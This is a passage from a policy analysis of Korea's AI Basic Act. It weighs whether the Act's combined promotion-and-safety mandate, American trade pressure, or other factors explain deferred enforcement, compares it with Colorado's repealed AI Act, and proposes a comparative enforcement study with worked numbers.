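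The fear of losing access to models, which British ministers also raised, is a stronger argument in a small market. But it can't fully explain Korea's deferral, which also covers local start-ups that can't move elsewhere.

### American trade pressure on Korea

On 18 August 2025, a week before the American and Korean presidents met, six trade associations representing American companies wrote to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. In the letter, published by CCIA (2025), they asked him to seek a public Korean commitment "to delay the implementation or enforcement of the AI Act". They also wanted five other outcomes, including permission to export detailed map data.

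Korea has since moved in the requested direction on both issues. It deferred enforcement of the AI Basic Act in January 2026 and conditionally approved Google's request to export map data in February, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Q1 2026 U.S.-Korea Trade, Investment, and Diplomacy Ledger*.

In the trade deal of November 2025, the United States and Korea made a broader commitment to ensure that American companies face no discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in laws on digital services, according to the US Trade Representative's summary, *The United States and Korea Agree to the Korea Strategic Trade*. The summary mentions network fees and online platforms but not the AI Basic Act. The journalist Sang-Young Park (2025) expected the deal to stall a Korean bill on online platforms. If it did, the deal delayed a digital bill that had no promotional half, and MSIT's dual mandate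 could not explain that delay.

Pressure continued in 2026. The Korea Times (2026) reported that the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress in April that he hoped for "outcomes" from Korea, Australia and the EU on digital regulation. In July, after an inquiry into Korea's treatment of the online retailer Coupang, a House of Representatives committee found that Korea's regulatory practices discriminated against American businesses. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Bilateral Trade Relations* (2026) notes that by mid-September the trade representative had not acted on a petition for a formal investigation into that case. The 12.5 per cent tariff imposed in July concerned imports made with forced labour, not AI rules.

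The timing suggests that trade pressure was not the main cause. Korea's science minister reaffirmed a policy of minimum regulation in April 2025, according to the International Trade Administration, four months before the associations' letter. The pressure could still have affected details, such as the ministry's decision to defer investigations as well as fines, or to give the largest foreign developers the same one-year deferral as everyone else, but none of the public documents shows that it did.

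American officials also object to Korea's industrial support. Their 2026 report on trade barriers has a new section on AI infrastructure, which criticises limits that MSIT placed on bids to supply processors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*. In November the trade representative proposed tariffs of up to 15 per cent over industrial policies that Washington blames for excess manufacturing capacity. Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* that the rate could rise to 25 per cent if talks fail. Seoul said it would keep its main industrial policies anyway. A government that accepts the risk of tariffs for its chip industry could also accept some risk for AI safety, so the policies it chooses to defend are some evidence of its priorities.

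A separate regulator could also face this pressure. Korea's president negotiates on behalf of the whole government and could ask parliament to weaken the regulator's law. But that would be more public than a minister quietly telling officials to wait.

### Less protection than what?

The fifth premise is the weakest, because it depends on what would have happened without the combined law. Critics usually compare the AI Basic Act with a strict safety statute. If parliament would otherwise have passed nothing, even a weak combined law may protect people better than no law.

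Suppose a strict law would prevent 80 of every 100 serious harms and a combined law 30. Without the combined law, parliament has a chance q of passing the strict law and keeping it in force, and otherwise passes nothing. The combined law then prevents more harm on average if

30 > q × 80

which means if q is below 37.5 per cent. The political bargain that Park, the law professor, described suggests that a separate safety law would have struggled, but also that its supporters had some votes to trade, so q was probably above zero. Nobody can put a good number on it.

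A weak law can also do harm by delaying a better one, since ministers can say that they have already dealt with the problem. Suppose that without a combined law, parliament would certainly pass the strict law after four years. With 100 potential harms a year, it would prevent 6 × 80 = 480 over ten years. A combined law passed at the start would do better if the strict law replaced it within 6.4 years, because

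6.4 × 30 + 3.6 × 80 = 480

It could therefore postpone the strict law by up to 2.4 years and still leave people no worse off.

So far, weak combined laws have attracted proposals to strengthen them. Japan's government outlined penalties within 15 months, and Korean lawmakers are trying to amend an Act that is less than a year old. Neither parliament has passed the stricter rules, so it is too early to say that the weak laws led to better ones.

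Korea's Act probably had some effect even without fines. The International Trade Administration advises American exporters to check their compliance before they launch a product in Korea, prepare notices in Korean and document how they manage risks, but we don't know from this how many exporters follow the advice. The agency also says Korea remains attractive because the government combines regulation with industrial support. If that is right, the promotional half of the Act gives companies a reason to accept the duties and stay.

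### Colorado's law without a promotional half

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 serves as a control case because it was a consumer protection law with no programme to build up an AI industry. It would have required reasonable care from developers and deployers of high-risk AI, as well as yearly impact assessments. If promotional mandates are what weaken safety laws, Colorado's should have fared better than Korea's.

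The Colorado AI Act never took effect. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a law that replaced the whole Act. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains.

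The replacement is also weaker. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments but keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2026), calls it a "lighter-touch regulatory regime".

Concern about growth reached Colorado's legislature without a promotional mandate. Technology companies warned that the Act would cause businesses to avoid the state, then negotiated for years with supporters of regulation (Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*). There was also federal pressure. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* lists the xAI lawsuit, a Justice Department intervention and a federal court injunction. The EU also postponed the high-risk duties in its AI law, which is mainly about safety.

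Korea's Act, by contrast, started on the planned day. On the timetable alone, the combined law did better than the separate one.

Korea compares less favorably once enforcement is considered. In July 2026, a Korean loan applicant had rights, but MSIT would not normally investigate violations of them, while an applicant in Colorado had no rights under the state's AI law. From January 2027, Colorado's attorney general will be able to seek up to $20,000 per violation, which is about the same as Korea's maximum fine. But if each applicant counts as a separate violation, a Colorado lender that failed to inform 500 people could owe $10 million. In Korea, MSIT usually has to issue an order before it can fine anyone.

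Colorado's experience shows that a safety law can be vulnerable to industrial pressure even when it has no promotional half. It is weaker evidence about enforcers with a dual mandate, because the state's attorney general never had a chance to enforce the original Act. Colorado is also only one American state, and it was under federal pressure. California kept to its timetable for frontier AI duties, which apply to far fewer companies than Colorado's rules for lenders and employers. The number of companies affected may again matter more than whether a law combines promotion with safety.

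### A test that could settle it

Comparing whole jurisdictions will not show whether the dilution claim or a rival explanation is correct, because Korea differs from California and the EU in too many ways. But the explanations predict different patterns of leniency.

| Explanation | Who would get lenient treatment | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional mandate | Companies the ministry supports or hopes to attract | Moving enforcement elsewhere |
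| New law | Everyone | Time and finished rules |
| Few frontier developers | Nobody in particular; cases would just be rare | More developers at the frontier |
| Small market | Foreign developers that could withhold models | Joint action by several countries |
| American trade pressure | American companies | A change of policy in Washington |

Researchers could start with developers that sell the same model in Korea, the EU and California. When a model causes an incident that affects all three, they would record when each authority learned of it, asked questions and gave an order. Comparing responses to the same incident holds the company, the model and the danger constant. They should count from the date each authority could first enforce its law, because otherwise older laws would look stricter just because they are older.

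A comparison within Korea between AI companies that MSIT supports and those it doesn't would be more revealing. If MSIT investigates the supported companies less often after similar complaints, the law's age and the size of the market can't explain the difference, since they are the same for both groups. Researchers would have to account for the fact that MSIT may choose better-run companies to support. If parliament later moved enforcement of Article 32 to another body, researchers could also compare enforcement before and after the move, using the labelling duties that stayed at MSIT as a control.

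Several of the figures they would need are missing.

| Measure | What is public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspections per covered firm: inspections in a year divided by firms that have the duty | Korea: neither number for frontier developers. EU: the AI Office's first formal requests went to more than 30 companies, but requests are not inspections |
| Days from incident to report | Australia: the dates of the Medicare breach. EU: OpenAI filed a report about the Graz wiki, but the Commission withheld its date. California: no summaries until January 2027 |
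| Orders issued, as a share of confirmed breaches | No reported orders on frontier models in Korea or the EU, and no count of confirmed breaches |
| Staff on each side | EU: 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Korea: budgets for both sides, but no matching staff numbers |

The help-desk totals that 조벼리 reported cannot fill these gaps, because they count companies' questions and not the ministry's responses to breaches.

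The number of frontier developers is another obstacle. Suppose authorities with a dual mandate inspect 20 per cent of covered firms a year and other authorities inspect 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need roughly

7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.2)² ≈ 36

firms in each group. No country has 36 frontier developers. Researchers would have to combine several years and jurisdictions, or study the labelling duties, which cover thousands of companies. In Korea, a study of labelling could produce results within a year of the grace period's end, if MSIT published its investigations and orders and marked which of the companies receive its support.
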